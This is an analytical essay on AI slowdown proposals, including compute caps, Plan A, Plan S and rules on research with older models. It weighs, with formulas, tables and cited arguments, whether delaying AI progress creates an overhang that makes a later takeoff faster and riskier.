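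The August paper goes further. Once AI can fully automate coding, companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish. That leaves 5% for capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would also help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the effective total for capabilities is about 10%.

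If a slowdown diverts compute from capabilities research to other uses, companies could move much of it back within days or weeks, because they use many of the same chips to serve customers and to do research. Raising capabilities research from an effective 10% of compute back to 64% would give it 6.4 times as much compute and make software progress about three times as fast.

Most of this jump only restores the pace the company would have had without the cap. The extra speed comes from chips bought during the delay. Larsen and Dean expect their cap to delay an intelligence explosion by a year. If compute grows 2.5-fold in that year, the later takeoff is about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without the delay, so the gain that would have taken 98 days takes 59. The effect is much smaller than under Plan A because the delay is much shorter.

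The outcome also depends on where the compute goes. A company that takes chips away from paying customers loses revenue and perhaps the customers too, so it has some reason not to reassign those chips. It can reassign idle chips, or chips doing internal safety research, without that loss. But serving customers also brings in money for more chips, so a cap of this kind could keep compute growing during a slowdown that might otherwise have discouraged investment.

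Software progress would continue even if frontier training stopped completely. In the strictest version of the August proposal, all compute goes to customers for a time. The proposal acknowledges that companies might generate data in advance for later training, and that people would keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently. Researchers could also keep thinking of experiments they didn't yet have the compute to run, and would start the most promising ones as soon as the rule ended.

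Another disadvantage of a constant percentage cap is that it adds most of its time in the early stages, when AI is weaker. Suppose a cap makes every stage take three times as long. A stage that would have lasted a year gains two years, but a later stage that would have lasted a month gains only two months. The AI Futures Project considers extra time in the later stages much more valuable, both because the risks are greater then and because more capable AI could help with safety research.

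The August paper therefore proposes another rule, under which companies may do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule has a larger effect when takeoff is fast, because a nine-month-old model is then much further behind the newest one. It also means that people outside the company would probably get to use a new model before it helped build the next one.

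But companies would still have their newer models. At the recent pace of progress, effective compute grows about twelvefold in nine months. If the rule ended suddenly, a company could put a much better model to work on AI research the same day. This software overhang consists of finished models, so using it requires no new discoveries or training runs.

The paper's preferred long-term option is a limit on risk itself, which outside assessors would estimate for each company. Companies could then move faster when they had good evidence of safety. They would also have a reason to agree on safer algorithms, even ones ten times less efficient. If the agreement broke down, they could return to the efficient versions and gain a factor of ten in efficiency, though for most methods they would first have to retrain their models. A company that avoids neuralese for safety could make the same kind of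 gain by adopting it later.

The US could adopt any of these rules alone, but probably not for long. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped. The US could then speed up again to stay ahead, so the plan includes a sudden end to the rule. The AI Futures Project considers mutual destruction of compute less important for a domestic slowdown than for an international one, because chips would have only a year to accumulate.

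### Holding back both

Besides Plan A, Larsen and Dean suggest Plan S as a more durable successor to their one-year delay. Timewell summarises Plan S as an indefinite halt, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted an international agreement of this kind. Supporters hope such a halt could gain more than 25 years.

If compute growth and software progress both stopped, takeoff would come later but would be no faster. This makes Plan S much less sensitive than Plan A to an early collapse. If the Plan S deal failed after two years, compute and software would be at the same level as when it began.

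A complete halt is hard to achieve, though, because a ban on large data centres wouldn't stop researchers from looking for better learning algorithms on small computers. Any method they found would add to the stock of unused techniques, and the first project to ignore the ban could use it. Chip technology might also advance for other purposes, which would let companies expand faster once the halt ended.

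Some readers of *AI 2040* would dismantle much of the chip industry as part of the deal, including the machines that make advanced chips. Rebuilding it would take years. If developers had only a tenth of the compute, they would need algorithms ten times as efficient to return to the same level of capability, which would further delay the start of takeoff. Takeoff would then be about 3.5 times slower than without the halt.

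Hidden projects are more dangerous under Plan S than under Plan A. Under Plan A, a hidden project with 100,000 chips would matter little, because the inspected data centres would have far more compute and more capable AI. Under Plan S, every legitimate project would have stopped, so the same hidden project could spend a decade improving its algorithms and end up ahead of everyone. The rest of the world would then have neither comparable AI nor the chips to build it quickly.

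The Plan A team takes the alternative seriously and told a critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". The comparison is uneven because the plans have had different amounts of scrutiny. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) says in its suggestions for further research that nobody has publicly worked through a rival plan as a scenario in nearly as much depth. Plan A's weaknesses may be easier to see partly because so much of it is written down.

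In the table below, takeoff speeds compare the time between the same two capability levels with and without the slowdown, and leave out unavoidable waiting:

| Design | Compute | Known but unused techniques | Undiscovered techniques | If the limit ends suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, enforcement fails | Grows 100-fold by 2033 and 10,000-fold by 2040 | A published stock, available to everyone | Many remain, and more chips make them easier to find | Takeoff is 3 to 25 times as fast in 2033, and 10 to 600 times as fast in 2040 |
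| Plan A, enforcement works | Falls back to about its level before the deal | The same published stock | Many remain | Takeoff runs at about its original speed from a more advanced start |
| Hardware freeze | Stays level | Few, unless governments also restrict software | Fewer remain each year | New chips take months or years to arrive, and takeoff is no faster at first |
| 15% research cap for a year | Keeps growing, but mostly serves customers | Some untested ideas | Slightly more remain | Research compute returns within weeks, and takeoff is about 1.7 times as fast |
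| Nine-month-old models only | Keeps growing | Newer models that companies can't use for research | Somewhat more remain | Better AI researchers start work the same day |
| Limit on assessed risk | Keeps growing | Efficient methods that companies avoid for safety | Depends on how strict the limit is | Companies return to the efficient methods, mostly after retraining |
| Plan S | Stays level, or falls if countries destroy chips | Few, apart from small-scale discoveries | Most remain | Takeoff is about as fast as before, or slower if chips are scarce |

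## Time gained before takeoff against time lost during it

A slowdown may be worthwhile even if it makes takeoff steeper, because it also adds time before takeoff begins. That depends on how much time it adds before takeoff and removes during it, and on what people can do with a month in each period.

### Adding up the months

Suppose a slowdown delays onset by D years. Takeoff would have lasted T years, but now it runs s times as fast and lasts T/s. The world gains D years before takeoff and loses T − T/s years during it, so superintelligence arrives later by:

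D − T(1 − 1/s)

Total time rises whenever D is larger than T(1 − 1/s), the time lost during takeoff. That loss can't exceed T, however large s becomes.

If a slowdown delays the start of takeoff by 24 months but makes takeoff five times as fast, a takeoff that would have lasted 12 months lasts 2.4. The loss of 9.6 months during takeoff is smaller than the delay, so superintelligence still arrives 14.4 months later. If a month during takeoff is worth v times as much as a month before it, the slowdown gains more than it loses as long as v is below 24/9.6, or 2.5.

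In practice s depends on D, since chips accumulate for as long as the delay lasts. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and onset comes at a fixed amount of effective compute, each year of delay makes takeoff about 1.7 times as fast. For a takeoff that would have lasted a year, that gives:

| Delay | Length of takeoff | Takeoff time lost | Superintelligence arrives later by | Break-even value of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
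| 6 months | 9.3 months | 2.7 months | 3.3 months | 2.2 |
| 1 year | 7.2 months | 4.8 months | 7.2 months | 2.5 |
| 2 years | 4.4 months | 7.6 months | 16.4 months | 3.1 |
| 4 years | 1.6 months | 10.4 months | 37.6 months | 4.6 |

The early months of a delay shorten takeoff the most, so a long slowdown gains more time before takeoff, per month of takeoff lost, than a short one does. But this ratio is a good measure only if every month of takeoff is equally valuable, which is doubtful. If governments need three months to notice a dangerous jump, agree on a response and carry it out, they would have enough time after a two-year delay but not after a four-year one.

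A slowdown can't shorten takeoff by more than it delays the start, unless it also changes something else, such as how many chips companies buy. On any given date, the delayed world has the same chips as the on-schedule world and worse software, so it can catch up but not overtake. For slow takeoffs, the formula can give a result that breaks this limit, because it holds compute fixed during takeoff. If takeoff would have lasted three years, the formula has a one-year delay removing 14 months of it, which would bring superintelligence forward by two months. This leaves out the chips that the on-schedule world would keep adding over those three years.

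### What a month of takeoff is worth

The 2023 forum post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* disputed the idea that pushing AI forward now can help safety by leaving less of an overhang. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose writing the post criticised, replied in a comment that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later, and called this "a really strong bet".

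Christiano guessed that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring the end date forward by only about half a year, because much of what drives progress still takes time, including improving chips, increasing investment, training new researchers and building products. Speeding AI up would therefore lose a year of early time and add half a year of later time. If later years were worth twice as much as early ones, the loss and the gain would cancel out.

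By the same guess, a slowdown gains a year now and loses half a year later, so it again breaks even when v is 2. The table gives 2.2 for a six-month delay. These figures are close partly by luck, because the table counts only chips and undiscovered algorithms, while Christiano was also thinking about money and people.

He thought later time was significantly more valuable. Researchers learn more from systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and companies and governments put more into safety as the danger gets closer. He considered most of the safety community's work at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to a catastrophe, though he thought the gap was smaller on average. Even so, he didn't favour speeding AI up in 2023. He thought faster progress had probably gone from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

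The case for valuing present time is stronger at the end of 2026. If a Superhuman AI Researcher is due in 2027, a slowdown now would give people more months to study systems only slightly weaker than those that will start the takeoff. Such a month is worth far more than one in 2015, so v should be closer to 1 than Christiano's tenfold comparison suggests.

The post rejected his argument for a different reason. It treated AI progress as an exponential curve, on which a small push now makes a large difference later. One critic in the discussion objected that if capability grows exponentially, doubling it today brings every later milestone forward by only one doubling time. More generally, in any model where the pace of progress depends only on how advanced AI already is, a one-year setback delays everything afterwards by a year. Developers can make up the lost time only if some other input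 keeps growing in the meantime, as chips do when a slowdown restricts only software.

Another participant described an ideal case for acceleration, in which pressing a button makes half of the remaining capabilities research happen at once, and a halt then lasts long enough to leave the end date unchanged. Safety researchers would get years with better models without the end date coming sooner. In reality, impressive models attract money and give people more time to find further improvements, so the end date would move. The worst kind of slowdown is the reverse, a long halt followed by an instant catch-up, because people would spend years with weaker models without delaying the end date.

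*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a later forum post, splits the case against pausing into two claims. The first is that most progress in alignment, or making AI systems pursue what people intend, will come from studying models close to superhuman level. The second is that AI will rebound so quickly after a pause that alignment research will be further behind at the same level of capability than it would have been without the pause. The post disputes the second claim because it puts a second-order effect, the rebound, above the first-order effect of having more time. It argues that such claims should be doubted until someone has worked through the details.

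This is a sensible default, but the rebound isn't small. In the table, the takeoff time lost is between a fifth and nearly half of the delay. All four slowdowns are therefore net losses if a month of takeoff is worth five earlier months, and net gains if it is worth two.

The value of v also depends on who does the safety work. If extra chips make AI systems 3.5 times as fast at capabilities research, they might speed up safety research by about as much, so the same amount of it would get done between the two capability levels as in a slower takeoff. But people wouldn't speed up. Legislators would still need weeks to pass an emergency law, and two rival governments would need at least as long to negotiate. A steeper takeoff therefore mainly reduces the time for human judgement, unless AI systems turn out to be much worse at safety research than at capabilities research. That is a real possibility,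 because safety results are harder to check.

An early slowdown can also leave companies less able to slow down later. A company that is six months ahead of its rivals, for example, can spend those months on caution once its systems become dangerous. *Slowing AI*, a forum post on the final period before dangerous AI, gives the example of a temporary ban on training runs above 10^25 operations. The ban would hold the leaders in place while everyone else caught up, so no company would still have a lead to use for caution. Raising the price of compute would slow all companies about equally, and limiting the spread of ideas would slow the followers most.

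### Would progress catch up?

All of this assumes that AI progress speeds up once a slowdown ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) examines that assumption for a cap on training compute, though most of its points also apply to a limit on software. It argues that a cap leads to rapid progress only if governments lift it suddenly or companies evade it, and only if developers can then return to roughly where they would have been without it.

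The second condition has two extreme possibilities. Developers might return all the way to the old trend, or they might only resume their old rate of progress, so that a two-year pause leaves them two years behind it. AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall between these but doesn't know where. For the one-year delay in the table, faster takeoff recovers about 40% of the lost time.

AI Impacts suggests considering how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained a model of the same size in 2018. If the 2018 model would have been almost as good, most of the progress since then came from compute, and developers could recover quickly from a compute cap. But a limit on software would then gain little time before takeoff, because growing compute would make up for most of the missing algorithms.

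Several feedback loops make a full catch-up less likely. Developers learn from each training run, so a run of 10^28 operations goes better if they did one of 10^27 the year before. Better models also bring in revenue, data and talented staff, and help with research. An industry that has not advanced for two years has missed these gains. AI Impacts therefore advises governments to plan for what follows a cap. A limit that rises gradually or is replaced by safety audits carries less risk of a sudden jump than one that simply expires.

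AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) looked for historical cases in which an outside event interrupted a steady trend, and rapid growth then brought the technology back to the trend because an important input had kept improving. The search covered several hundred graphs of technological progress, drawn from 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, and didn't resume in earnest until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. Once someone put one in a car built for the record, the record rose extremely fast for two years, then stalled again just short of the old trend. But few people spent much money on the record. In a more important field, someone might have tried the new technology years earlier and avoided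 the jump.

Other graphs also showed progress slowing and then speeding up, but no outside restriction had caused the slowdown. The capacity of optical cables stalled because the next generation of cables needed three technical changes at once, and then it returned to its trend. Particle accelerators advanced in bursts as new designs replaced designs that had reached their limits.

AI Impacts also considered technologies that governments or scientists had restricted:

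| Case | Restriction | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol in the United States | Prohibition, 1920 to 1933 | Americans drank less than before the ban. AI Impacts found no comparable figures on production costs |
| Recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources | A temporary halt to experiments in 1974 | Strict guidelines replaced the halt in 1975, and the rules are still tighter than before it |
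| Nuclear power in the United States | Growing safety regulation after the 1960s | Falling construction costs began to rise. Advocates of looser rules hope only to return to 1960s costs |

People think about AI differently from how they think about other technologies, such as nuclear power. If nuclear advocates believed in overhangs, they would expect deregulation to lower costs to where the 1960s trend would have taken them by now. They all predict far higher costs than that.

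AI Impacts offers three explanations for the lack of examples. Temporary bans tend to become permanent or give way to other restrictions. Investors and students leave a field that governments have stopped, and the students are slow to come back. And when a restricted technology is a major source of demand for one of its inputs, as AI is for advanced chips, that input improves more slowly too. AI Impacts concludes that after a pause, AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower pace than return quickly to its old trend.

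The search shows that the conditions for an overhang rarely occur together, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when they do. A proper test needs an outside restriction, an input that keeps improving, and a complete end to the restriction. Among the cases examined, only the land speed record clearly had all three, and it did largely catch up. Participants in the LessWrong discussion of the search raised the US navy between the world wars as another possible example, but navies grow mainly in response to the international situation.

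AI also differs from most of these technologies. According to a comment on the AI Impacts article, progress in other technologies usually depends on research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may depend on compute, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause. Losing talent should also matter less, because AI may be able to do its own research and development, which no technology in the search could. If it can do so by the time a slowdown ends, a company with enough chips can run AI researchers instead of rehiring the people who left.

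### How long a delay keeps paying

A longer delay has drawbacks even if takeoff stays the same length. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) lists overhangs among the ways a slowdown can backfire, since the built-up progress could harm a civilisation that hasn't adapted to it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself in the essay, still thinks people should try hard to gain the ability to restrain AI.

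His basic test assumes an ideal slowdown that applies everywhere and lasts as long as decision-makers want. During the slowdown, people still die of other causes, and humanity still faces the risk of nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If safe superintelligence would remove those dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than the other dangers add that year.

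Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of death for someone alive today at 0.75%, based on about 60 million deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. For existential catastrophes unrelated to AI, he uses 0.1% a year. To be worthwhile, each year of delay has to lower AI risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on whether the goal is to protect humanity's whole future or living people. He thinks this is quite easy to achieve for a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

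Bostrom reached a less favourable result in a 2026 analysis that counts only people alive now. He assumed a 2.5% yearly risk of death, which Carlsmith considers too high, and found that delays of more than a few years were generally not worthwhile. In his model, even a 99% starting risk doesn't by itself justify a long delay, because the value of waiting depends on how quickly the risk falls.

We can add the steeper takeoff to Carlsmith's test. In the example with a two-year delay and a fivefold speed-up, suppose each year of delay lowers AI risk by one percentage point, for a total of 2 points. Superintelligence arrives 1.2 years later, which adds about 0.12 points of other existential risk. The slowdown is worthwhile unless losing 9.6 months of takeoff raises AI risk by more than 1.88 points. On these numbers, the steeper takeoff is a much stronger objection to the slowdown than the extra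 exposure to other catastrophes.

If AI makes biological weapons easier to build during a slowdown and defences don't keep up, that exposure could grow and make waiting more dangerous. Weaker AI tools might also reduce the exposure by curing diseases or strengthening those defences.

Carlsmith expects the first few years of a pause to be the most valuable, because researchers can make the easiest safety improvements first. But in the table, the first year of delay removes 4.8 months of takeoff, while the second removes another 2.8. A short slowdown therefore allows the most valuable safety research per month of delay but also loses the most takeoff time per month.

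Others may also catch up during a long slowdown. Carlsmith uses an older estimate that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. If software efficiency instead grew tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's current best guess, the first project would take one year and the second two. Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a pause if fewer researchers work on capabilities and have less compute for experiments. Even so, he doubts that countries could sustain a pause for decades, mainly because they can't easily verify what algorithms their rivals are developing.

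He also warns against planning for a single pause after which the race suddenly resumes. He prefers restrictions that apply again at each new level of capability, with developers moving on once they meet the safety standard for the next level. If such rules stayed in force after recursive self-improvement began, takeoff would last as long as the safety work required.

### How the verdict depends on the original risk

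In Forethought's critique of Plan A, Davidson contrasts two views of what would happen without a slowdown. If an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it 100 times faster can't add much risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented a software explosion and the risk of extinction was only 10%, building up chips could raise that risk greatly.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a slowdown that holds would cut the 10% risk to 2%, and one that collapses would raise it to 40%. The slowdown then lowers the overall risk only if the chance of collapse is below about 21%. Now suppose a slowdown that holds would cut the 99% risk to 60%, and one that collapses would raise it to 99.5%. The slowdown then lowers the overall risk even if the chance of collapse is 98%.

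The case for slowing down is strongest when the risk without a slowdown is high and a few years of work would reduce it substantially. High risk alone isn't enough. Someone might put the risk at 99% because they think alignment would take fifty years of research, in which case neither a two-year delay nor a steeper takeoff would change it much.

Whether a delay helps depends on the length of the original takeoff as well as the risk. A two-year delay can shorten a three-month takeoff by at most three months, so it is a net gain unless a month of takeoff is worth more than eight earlier months. People who expect a very fast takeoff therefore have the least reason to worry that a delay would make it faster.

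Someone who expects a gradual takeoff has much more to lose. Suppose AI would have taken over research in 2030 and then improved slowly for ten years, held back by a lack of compute for experiments, until it reached superintelligence in 2040. Now suppose governments instead agree to stop software progress in 2030, and the agreement collapses at the end of 2039, when there are enough chips to complete the takeoff in weeks. Superintelligence still arrives around 2040, but people have spent the decade with weaker systems and have only weeks to deal with changes that would otherwise have taken ten years.
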